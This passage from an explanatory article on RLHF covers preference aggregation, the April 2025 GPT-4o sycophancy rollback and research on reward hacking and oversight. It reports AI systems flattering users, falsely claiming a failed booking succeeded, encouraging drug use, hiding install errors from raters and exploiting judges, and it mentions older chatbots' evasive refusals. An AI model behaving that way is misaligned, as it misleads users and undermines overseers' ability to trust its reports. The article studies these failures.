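Personalisation goes further by giving each user their own reward. Learning one from scratch would take too many comparisons, so researchers usually start with shared components, such as brevity or warmth, and use a few of the user's choices to estimate how much weight to give each one. Community Alignment suits this work better than PRISM because its typical rater made 67 comparisons, while PRISM's made 19. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Personalisation also does nothing for people other than the user who are affected by an answer.

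People can also discuss a question before they judge the answers, as members of a citizens' assembly do. Kirk and colleagues note that this may produce different results from asking people individually. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that jurors could each rank the same answers and the developer could combine the rankings with a voting rule chosen in advance. But a jury of ten costs ten times as much as one rater, even without discussion, and a reward model like InstructGPT's needs rankings for tens of thousands of prompts. Deliberation is therefore more practical for agreeing on general rules than for labelling individual answers.

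### Are preferences the right target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that better ways of combining preferences wouldn't solve the underlying problem. A preference records that someone ranked one option above another, but not why. One rater may choose a short answer because she is in a hurry, and another because the long answer contained a mistake. Their clicks look identical, but the two raters would want different things from the next answer.

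People also build their preferences out of values that may have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where you risk poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom. Someone may be unable to say which is better and still not think they are equally good, and a single score can't represent that. Preferences also change, and people can adapt them to bad circumstances, so it is unclear which version of a person's preferences a system should satisfy.

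They propose training AI systems to follow standards that suit each system's role and that the people affected should negotiate. A good assistant, for example, would respect a user's values, leave hard choices to the user and refuse to harm others. They accept learned rewards for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade cost against comfort. They also think that much of RLHF already works as they recommend, though researchers describe it differently. InstructGPT's raters judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, rather than saying what they wanted for themselves.

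The traditional defence of combining preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In 1955 he proved that if individuals and the group all follow the standard rules of rational choice, and the group prefers whatever all its members prefer, then the group must maximise a weighted sum of individual benefits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject some of those rules. Even if we accept the rules, calculating the sum requires knowing how much each person gains or loses, which pooled comparisons don't measure.

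The practical case for preferences is stronger. Almost anyone can compare two answers, but few people could write down a full set of standards. Comparisons also leave a record that others can check. Anyone with the 23 rankings can recount them under another rule and see whether the winner changes. Such a check is much harder when a developer declares what a good assistant would do. Conitzer and colleagues argue that consulting a wider range of people and combining their views openly would make systems fairer, reduce the chance of missing something important and win broader public support.

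Role-based standards wouldn't remove the need to combine opinions, because people disagree about standards too. PRISM's participants mostly agreed that a chatbot should be factual but disagreed about whether it should reflect their values. Their survey answers were also weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing particular models, although differences between the two tasks may partly explain this. A developer who asked people only for their principles could therefore build a chatbot that follows those principles but that people dislike using.

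## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: approval as a reward

A chatbot trained on what people like can be enjoyable to use but tell them what they want to hear. This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

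Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. A sycophantic chatbot might agree with a false claim, praise poor work, or drop a correct answer when the user objects.

### The release and the withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of somebody pretending to have an eating disorder.

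On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published that week, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, such as rewards for being correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

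Adding a new reward can change which response scores highest, even if the old reward stays the same. Suppose the main reward gives 2 to a candid review of a weak business plan and 1.5 to a flattering one. If a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 0.2 and 0.9, the flattering review now scores higher, with a total of 2.4 against 2.2.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account includes a test with only the thumbs reward removed, so it is unclear how much that reward contributed.

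### Good numbers and uneasy testers

OpenAI's automatic tests of the new model generally looked good. The company also gave the new version to a small group of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. But such tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, so they partly measured the same approval the model had been trained to win.

Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no pre-launch test for it. It had to choose between good numbers and a few testers' impressions. It went with the numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

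### Do people prefer agreement?

A rating that users click just after reading an answer measures how they react to it. Someone who shows a chatbot their business plan knows at once whether the reply was pleasant, but may not find out for a year whether it was right.

There was already evidence that such judgements favour agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to a correct answer, the chatbots often backed down. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

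To test whether human feedback was responsible, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier or a better match for the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a weight to each feature so that the weighted sum predicted the rater's choice. The result was in effect a Bradley–Terry reward model with 23 inputs, and it correctly predicted 71.3% of new choices, almost as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

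No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though an assertive tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of winning.

In another experiment, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and had a language model write a persuasive paragraph in favour of each. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these paragraphs above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. Because the bare corrections were only one sentence long, the reward model may have rewarded detail as much as agreement. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the false paragraphs, but on the hardest misconceptions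 the false paragraph still scored higher 45% of the time.

Crowd workers, who weren't allowed to look anything up, also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They were judging replies to someone else's supposed false belief, and a user who actually held that belief might have been more likely to prefer a reply that agreed with it.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker than many researchers had assumed. The researchers graded how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human comparisons. They then measured the gap between the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one and the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

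| Dataset | Who judged | Gap for any agreement | Gap for unwarranted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Crowd workers imagining they were the user | 10.6 points | 2.3 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public voting on answers to their own prompts | 8.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Community Alignment | Recruited raters in five countries | 1.5 points | 0.1 points |

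Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. The results also depended heavily on who was judging. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer had a 23.4-point advantage in Chatbot Arena, while the less agreeable one had a slight advantage in Community Alignment. A language model graded the answers. Grades from two other models often differed on individual answers but showed overall gaps in the same direction.

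### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

A weak preference in the data can produce a strong tendency in the policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this using the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty.

A smaller β amplifies the raters' preference, as in the example of raters who split 60 to 40. If answers that side with a mistaken user win 56% of comparisons against corrections, and the starting model sides with the user 30% of the time, the best policy sides with the user 35% of the time when β is 1 and 83% when β is 0.1.

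The same calculation applies to anything raters slightly favour. Longer answers look more thorough, and confident answers sound better informed, whether or not they are. The result is a form of overoptimisation, but a more accurate reward model wouldn't fix it, because the raters did prefer those answers.

Training can make agreement with the user more common even when corrections score higher on average. Suppose half of the starting model's answers correct the user and score 1. The other half agree with the user. Nine in ten of those score 0, but one in ten is so charming that it scores 2. With β at 1, the share of agreeing answers falls from 50% to 38%. With β at 0.2, it rises to 94%, because the policy now mostly gives the charming answers that were rare in the starting model. A developer who checked for sycophancy after light training would get a misleading result.

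In practice the effects have been mixed. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the answers became less likely to repeat a user's mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to give biased praise to work they liked. It was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so its earlier training probably contributed too.

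### Hearts as a reward

Meta published a more detailed account of training on users' clicks in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and the paper reports that about 0.1% of replies get one. Hearts are concentrated in chats about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often give them when saying goodbye.

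The team trained a reward model on a million replies to predict hearts. The team counted every reply without a heart as a negative example, although most readers never click. TAMER, by contrast, learned nothing when a trainer gave no feedback. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's predictions still had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

The researchers then added this reward to existing ones for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test, giving hearts a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. If the starting rate was one reply in a thousand, the 28% increase is about three extra hearts per 10,000 replies. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and the chatbot's tone became more "positive and bubbly".

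When the team optimised too hard for heart reactions, the model learned to end its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely give a heart to a reply that refuses their request.

### Training on simulated users

Testing how far this could go on real people would be unethical, so in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated users with language models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

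In one of the four settings, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly if told. The chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In a setting modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when the user wanted encouragement. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

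The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else.

The remedies they tried were unreliable. In the therapy setting, harmful replies remained common even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. Another remedy used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. The chatbot then stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the trained models.

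The researchers picked settings where they expected bad behaviour and designed the simulated users to reward it. The experiment therefore shows what training on clicks can produce if some users reward bad behaviour, but not how often real users do.

### Paid raters and clicking users

InstructGPT's raters were paid to judge answers that OpenAI had selected, and they followed written instructions. A user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down has no instructions and chooses whether to respond, and no algorithm has picked the question for its usefulness. The developer usually gets at most one click per reply, so it can't compare several people's judgements of the same answer.

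Voluntary clicks can badly misrepresent what readers think of an answer. Suppose 10,000 people read a candid reply, and 9,000 are satisfied and 1,000 are annoyed. If 1% of the satisfied readers click thumbs up and 10% of the annoyed readers click thumbs down, the reply gets 90 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down. Only 47% of the clicks are positive, although 90% of readers were satisfied. People who stopped using the chatbot because they were tired of its flattery don't click at all.

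Users have one important advantage over paid raters because they know what they wanted, while a contractor has to guess from a stranger's request. OpenAI still considers users' clicks useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

But a chatbot can also adapt to individual users in a way it can't adapt to paid raters. Williams and colleagues point out that a model normally has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. When users give the feedback, the person judging the answer also wrote the prompt, which may reveal that they are lonely, angry or easily led.

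Real users' ratings show some of this pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs or make moral judgements and personal decisions for them. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in the feedback data, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got thumbs up more often than average.

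Users may not notice the flattery either. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

### Ways to reduce flattery

Developers can tell paid raters not to reward flattery, as OpenAI now does in Project Lily. But instructions can also encourage flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers then chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy and trained a small Llama model using an AI judge that followed the rules. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the rules favoured the opposite values.

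Another option is to ask for judgements later. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The Claude study by Sharma and colleagues offers some support for this. Ratings were well below average where users seemed to have already acted on Claude's scripts or moral verdicts, and some of these users said they regretted sending messages Claude had written.

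Late judgements are harder to collect and to link to a particular answer. A developer might use return visits instead, but flattery may increase those too. At Meta, new users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. Han and colleagues warn that long-term measures such as retention can be much harder to predict from a model's replies.

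OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. A good test has to account for whether the user is right, because otherwise a chatbot that contradicted everybody would get a perfect score.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. The developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and the penalty doesn't remove sycophancy that the starting model had.

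### Do newer models flatter less?

Some developers have measured less sycophancy in their newer models. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. Google also reported less sycophancy in Gemini 3. Each company uses its own tests, so these results can't be used to rank models from different companies.

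Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same 3,298 messages, each containing a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6, but not the leading models of late 2026. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero. A low rate is therefore possible, but newer models don't always have one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the newer models, agreed inappropriately 24.3% of the time, compared with an average of 21.4% for the other 13.

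All 14 models became more sycophantic when the researchers put a one-paragraph description of the user before the message. The increase averaged 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A description of an unrelated person made almost no difference on average. The users were invented and the models answered without extended reasoning, so the figures may not match everyday use. But many chatbots now store such descriptions as memories, and OpenAI had already noticed in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

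## An experiment with hurried evaluators: answers that raters cannot check

A policy can win approval without flattery, even from raters who care only about the truth, if they lack the time or information to check its answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid people to judge answers a model gave before and after RLHF. The evaluators approved more of the answers given after RLHF, although these were barely more accurate, if at all.

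### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

The first task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but reading all of it would take most people about 15 minutes. The official answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

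The second task used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every official test, with an average of 34 tests per problem. Evaluators had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests.

The 35 people who judged the QuALITY answers were native English speakers hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged the programs. The researchers had dropped 20 other recruits for poor accuracy, carelessness or cheating. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements, for example $3 instead of $1.50 for a QuALITY question.

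These evaluators only measured the results and did not supply the training reward. The researchers used PPO to train models with 7 billion parameters. For QuALITY, they tried two reward models, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a task-specific one trained on earlier human judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they noticed in a pilot study that people wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests. This reward correlated with the evaluators' judgements at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between evaluators, while true correctness correlated with those judgements at only 0.49.

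### More approval without more accuracy

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Change in true accuracy | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 points | −1.8 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 points | Little change | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | Little change | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

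The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers with wrong answers.

The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Even so, between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes.

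The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs were more tangled and avoided the kinds of mistake people look for first. One of them passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem, also wrong, passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

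When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for answers that were actually correct, accuracy rose and wrong answers misled people far less often. The misleading answers therefore came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### Why careful raters can still reward errors

Let a be the share of answers that are correct, t the rate at which raters accept correct answers and f the rate at which they accept wrong ones. Then:

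approval = a × t + (1 − a) × f

Suppose a policy answers 50% of questions correctly, and evaluators approve 80% of its correct answers and 47% of its wrong ones. They then approve 63.5% of all its answers. If the policy makes its errors harder to notice, so that evaluators approve 70% of wrong answers, overall approval rises to 75% with no gain in accuracy. To reach 75% without hiding errors, the policy would have to raise its accuracy from 50% to 85%. Hiding errors also weakens the incentive to be right. Each extra point of accuracy adds 0.33 points of approval when evaluators approve 47% of wrong answers, but only 0.1 when they approve 70%.

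This happens whenever raters miss some errors and the policy can influence which ones they miss, even if the raters are careful and unbiased.

### How far the result carries over

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the QuALITY experiment. The training code cut each story to 482 tokens, and according to a check with GPT-4o, about 87% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the training, the policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. In the original experiment, the policy's true accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after, no better than guessing.

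They then gave the policy and the reward model the full story, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Next, they kept the newer model and the reasoning but again hid the story from the reward model and shortened it for the policy. The policy learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose.

Wen's team replied that the limits were part of the design, since real raters can't read long passages either. That justifies hiding the story from the reward model, but not from the policy. The experiment is good evidence that a policy with no way to find the right answer learns to sound right, but weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. Chandna and colleagues found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't repeat the human study or retrain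 the programming models.

Current models can read the whole story and often answer correctly, so they can more often win approval without misleading raters. Paid specialists should also catch more errors than students with ten minutes, though Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators of different ability. But the important factor is how much of the work a rater can check. A lawyer paid for 20 minutes can't check a 300-page contract, and a programmer may see only a summary of what a coding agent did.

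### When hiding an error scores higher than reporting it

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse raters who see only part of what happened. Such a rater sees a record o, such as a log file, and has some belief B(s|o) about how likely each possible history s is. If G(s) is the true return of a history, the record looks as good as the average return the rater expects:

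apparent return of o = sum over s of B(s|o) × G(s)

The rater compares records by their apparent returns, following the Bradley–Terry formula. Ordinary RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it trains the policy to maximise the apparent return.

In one of their examples, an AI agent installs graphics drivers, which earns a reward of 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a command that hides error messages, and a hidden failure subtracts 1 more. If the log shows only the driver installation, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure.

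Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the rater thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean success or failure. The rater then expects a silent log to be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, while a visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
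| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide errors, even though the rater dislikes hidden errors and suspects them half the time. The agent scores higher by reporting errors only if the rater is more than 83% sure that a log showing no errors means a failure was hidden.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1. But a rater who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure values that log at −4.4, which is lower than the average return of −2.5 from an open attempt. The agent therefore tries to install CUDA, which will probably fail, just to leave a complete log.

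Lang and colleagues call the first fault deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, which means giving up real value to look better. They prove that any policy RLHF selects that isn't the best must have at least one of these faults compared with the best one. The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that each history always produces the same record.

### When the true reward can be recovered

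A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could try to work backwards from their choices to the true returns. This fails if two different sets of returns would produce the same choices. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched error messages off. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, adding 10 to the return of one and subtracting 10 from the other doesn't change the average, so the rater's choices stay the same. No number of comparisons can show which returns are right, and one set that fits the choices gives hiding errors a very high return.

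Comparisons determine the returns, up to a constant, only if every change to the rewards that does more than shift all returns equally also changes how good some record looks to the rater. This holds in another of their examples, in which an agent installs Python and then may install NumPy, a library. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so the log is the same as if the agent had stopped early. But the rewards for installing Python and for stopping also count in other runs with unambiguous logs. The rater's answers about those runs determine the value of stopping, and the value of a successful NumPy installation follows.

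Lang and colleagues tested a correction for the rater's beliefs in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed. The correction led to the best policy in three cases, one of them by luck. In the fourth, shown in the table above, the agent still hid errors.

Nobody can list a person's beliefs about every possible history, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of a few features. The raters who praised the robot hand believed it had grasped the object when it only seemed to, so the algorithm should have rewarded grasping. The algorithm can recover the value of each feature if the rater's beliefs vary enough between examples. If a rater always believes that a firm grip and a gentle movement occurred together, it can learn only their combined value. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to estimate what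 raters believe, but their paper is theoretical.

### Errors that all raters share

Suppose each rater's score is the true quality plus a shared error b and a private random error with standard deviation σ. The average of n scores has an expected squared error of:

b² + σ² ÷ n

If b is 1 and σ is 2, this is 5 with one rater, 1.4 with ten and 1.004 with a thousand. More labels average out the raters' private errors but not the error they share.

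Comparisons have the same problem. If a program has a bug that quick tests miss, 70% of raters may prefer it to a correct but plainer program. Collecting more labels only makes the reward model's estimate of that 70% more precise, and majority voting makes the wrong label more likely, as with the made-up legal case. Dawid–Skene would probably estimate a low accuracy for the one rater who regularly finds such bugs.

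Better query selection doesn't help either. Once every reward model in an ensemble predicts a 70% chance that raters will prefer the faulty program, the information gain from querying that comparison is 0, so an active learner selects a different query.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected answers from more than 420 people on nine sets of questions. Across the eight sets that weren't too easy for the AI model, majority voting raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 49.9%. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether people can spot sabotage by AI agents, individuals were right 43.8% of the time and the majority 42.2%. That set had only 64 questions, but the result fits the theory that voting can't fix a mistake most people make.

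### Helping raters judge

The main response to these problems is to give raters the information they lack. A model can criticise an answer, two models can debate it, or a system can divide the task into parts that a person can check. Researchers call this scalable oversight. However, the model or system that helps the rater can also be wrong.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked factual claims with an AI assistant. When the assistant gave a wrong verdict with evidence and reasoning, much as a written critique would, people did significantly worse than without help. Xu and colleagues showed people a model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the model alone scored 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right. When the model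 was wrong, which is when a developer most needs human raters, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

Help can even lead raters to make the same errors. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowd workers labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. Models then scored much higher when graded against these labels than against unaided ones. Paying for accuracy may not prevent this. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people correcting an AI's data entries had a slight tendency to leave errors in place, and that bonuses for the best performers didn't improve accuracy.

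Debate at least shows the rater the case against an answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological subjects. About half the participants started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one statement and answered questions, which is closer to ordinary RLHF, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

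The researchers combined people's choices into a group answer, giving more weight to choices made with more confidence. The group answers were correct 45.8% of the time before a debate and 65.3% after it. The debate had given people new information, which voting alone can't do.

Results with debate vary. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, debate neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because people ignored it. Training puts more pressure on a rater than a single test does. Carro and colleagues describe research in which models trained to win debates became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge, a weaker language model.

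Dividing a task into parts helps only if the problem appears in at least one of the parts. Xu and colleagues had a model split each question into smaller ones and passed the uncertain ones to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on QuALITY but fell by 41.7 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, though each figure comes from 30 questions at most. The method did not improve the detection of deception. For example, the model split a question about a gardening conversation into questions about gardening, none of which covered whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

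Giving raters more time and better tools avoids the risk of a misleading helper, but it costs more. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgements based on partial records with a few expensive ones based on everything that happened. In the CUDA example, a rater who saw the hidden error would value hiding it at 3 and reporting it at 3.5, so the agent would gain nothing by hiding it. For a real agent, checking everything that happened may mean paying someone to read thousands of lines of logs.

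## Constitutional AI and automatic checkers: training with fewer human labels

Human judgements are expensive, so developers have looked for ways to train models with fewer of them. A language model can judge answers by standards that people have written, or a program can check the answers.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chatbot at Anthropic to give less harmful answers without using any human labels of harm. Instead, they wrote a list of short principles, which they called a constitution. The method has five steps:

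1. People write the principles. Bai and colleagues used 16 for criticising and revising answers and 16 for comparing them.
2. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It criticises its answer by a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it, then repeats this until it has made four revisions.
3. A new model learns to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
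4. The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model judges which is better by a randomly chosen principle.
5. A reward model learns from these judgements, and reinforcement learning trains the model from step 3 to score higher.

In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the first answer recommends an app. The critique points out that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and the revised answer advises against it.

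The critiques were often inaccurate. One critique of an answer about shoplifting was that mentioning the law might be too intense for young children, although the user hadn't mentioned children. The revised answers were still generally less harmful than the originals. Large models did almost as well when they revised their answers without writing a critique first.

One of the principles given to the feedback model in step 4 was to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The model's judgement was a probability, such as 75% for the first answer, and the reward model was trained to match it. When the feedback model reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were usually close to 0% or 100%, and the policy trained on them gave more extreme answers. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model,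 lowering a 98% preference to 60% reduces the implied gap between the two answers' scores from 3.9 to 0.41.

Training still required much human work. The feedback model supplied 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, but human raters supplied all 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and the model that produced the critiques had learned from human feedback.

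### Results in 2022

Crowd workers talked with the finished models and compared their answers. They judged the models trained with AI feedback less harmful than models trained on human labels of both helpfulness and harmlessness. The new models also almost never gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", which had been common in Anthropic's earlier chatbots.

This wasn't a fair test of AI labels against human ones, because the instructions to workers had changed. When Anthropic collected the human labels, it only asked workers which answer was more harmless, which probably led them to favour evasive replies. In the new tests, it told workers to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The new tests therefore penalised the evasiveness that the older models had learned.

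The comparison does show a practical advantage of written principles. A developer who changes their mind about evasiveness can reword a principle and have the feedback model label everything again, instead of paying human raters to start over.

AI feedback did not prevent overoptimisation. After too much training, the model scolded users or, in answering most of the harmful prompts, added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

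### Written standards at Anthropic and OpenAI

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a longer constitution that explains the reasons behind them. The company uses the constitution at various stages of training. Claude also uses it to produce training data, including conversations, answers that fit the constitution's values, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic doesn't say what proportion of the rankings come from Claude. It warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

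OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude, but the Model Spec is mainly for people, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI trains its models towards the behaviour described in the Model Spec and tests whether they follow it, but has no single method for teaching all of it.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to what people intend, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company has been exploring new training methods to help models learn these values and will share the results later. OpenAI acknowledged that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. It still uses thousands of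 contractors, so its written standards have not replaced human raters.

### Checking a mathematics problem

Some tasks need no judge, because a program can check the answer and give what is called a verifiable reward. Suppose the question is how many positive whole numbers divide 360 exactly. Since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, the answer is 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. The policy writes out a solution, and the checker gives a reward of 1 if the final number is 24 and 0 if it isn't.

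A checker that compares only the final answer with the correct one takes almost no compute to run, and flattery doesn't affect its score. But it doesn't check the reasoning, so when the correct answer is 24, a policy that divides 360 by 15 for no good reason still earns the full reward. A crude checker can also reject a correct answer because of its format, such as "twenty-four" instead of "24".

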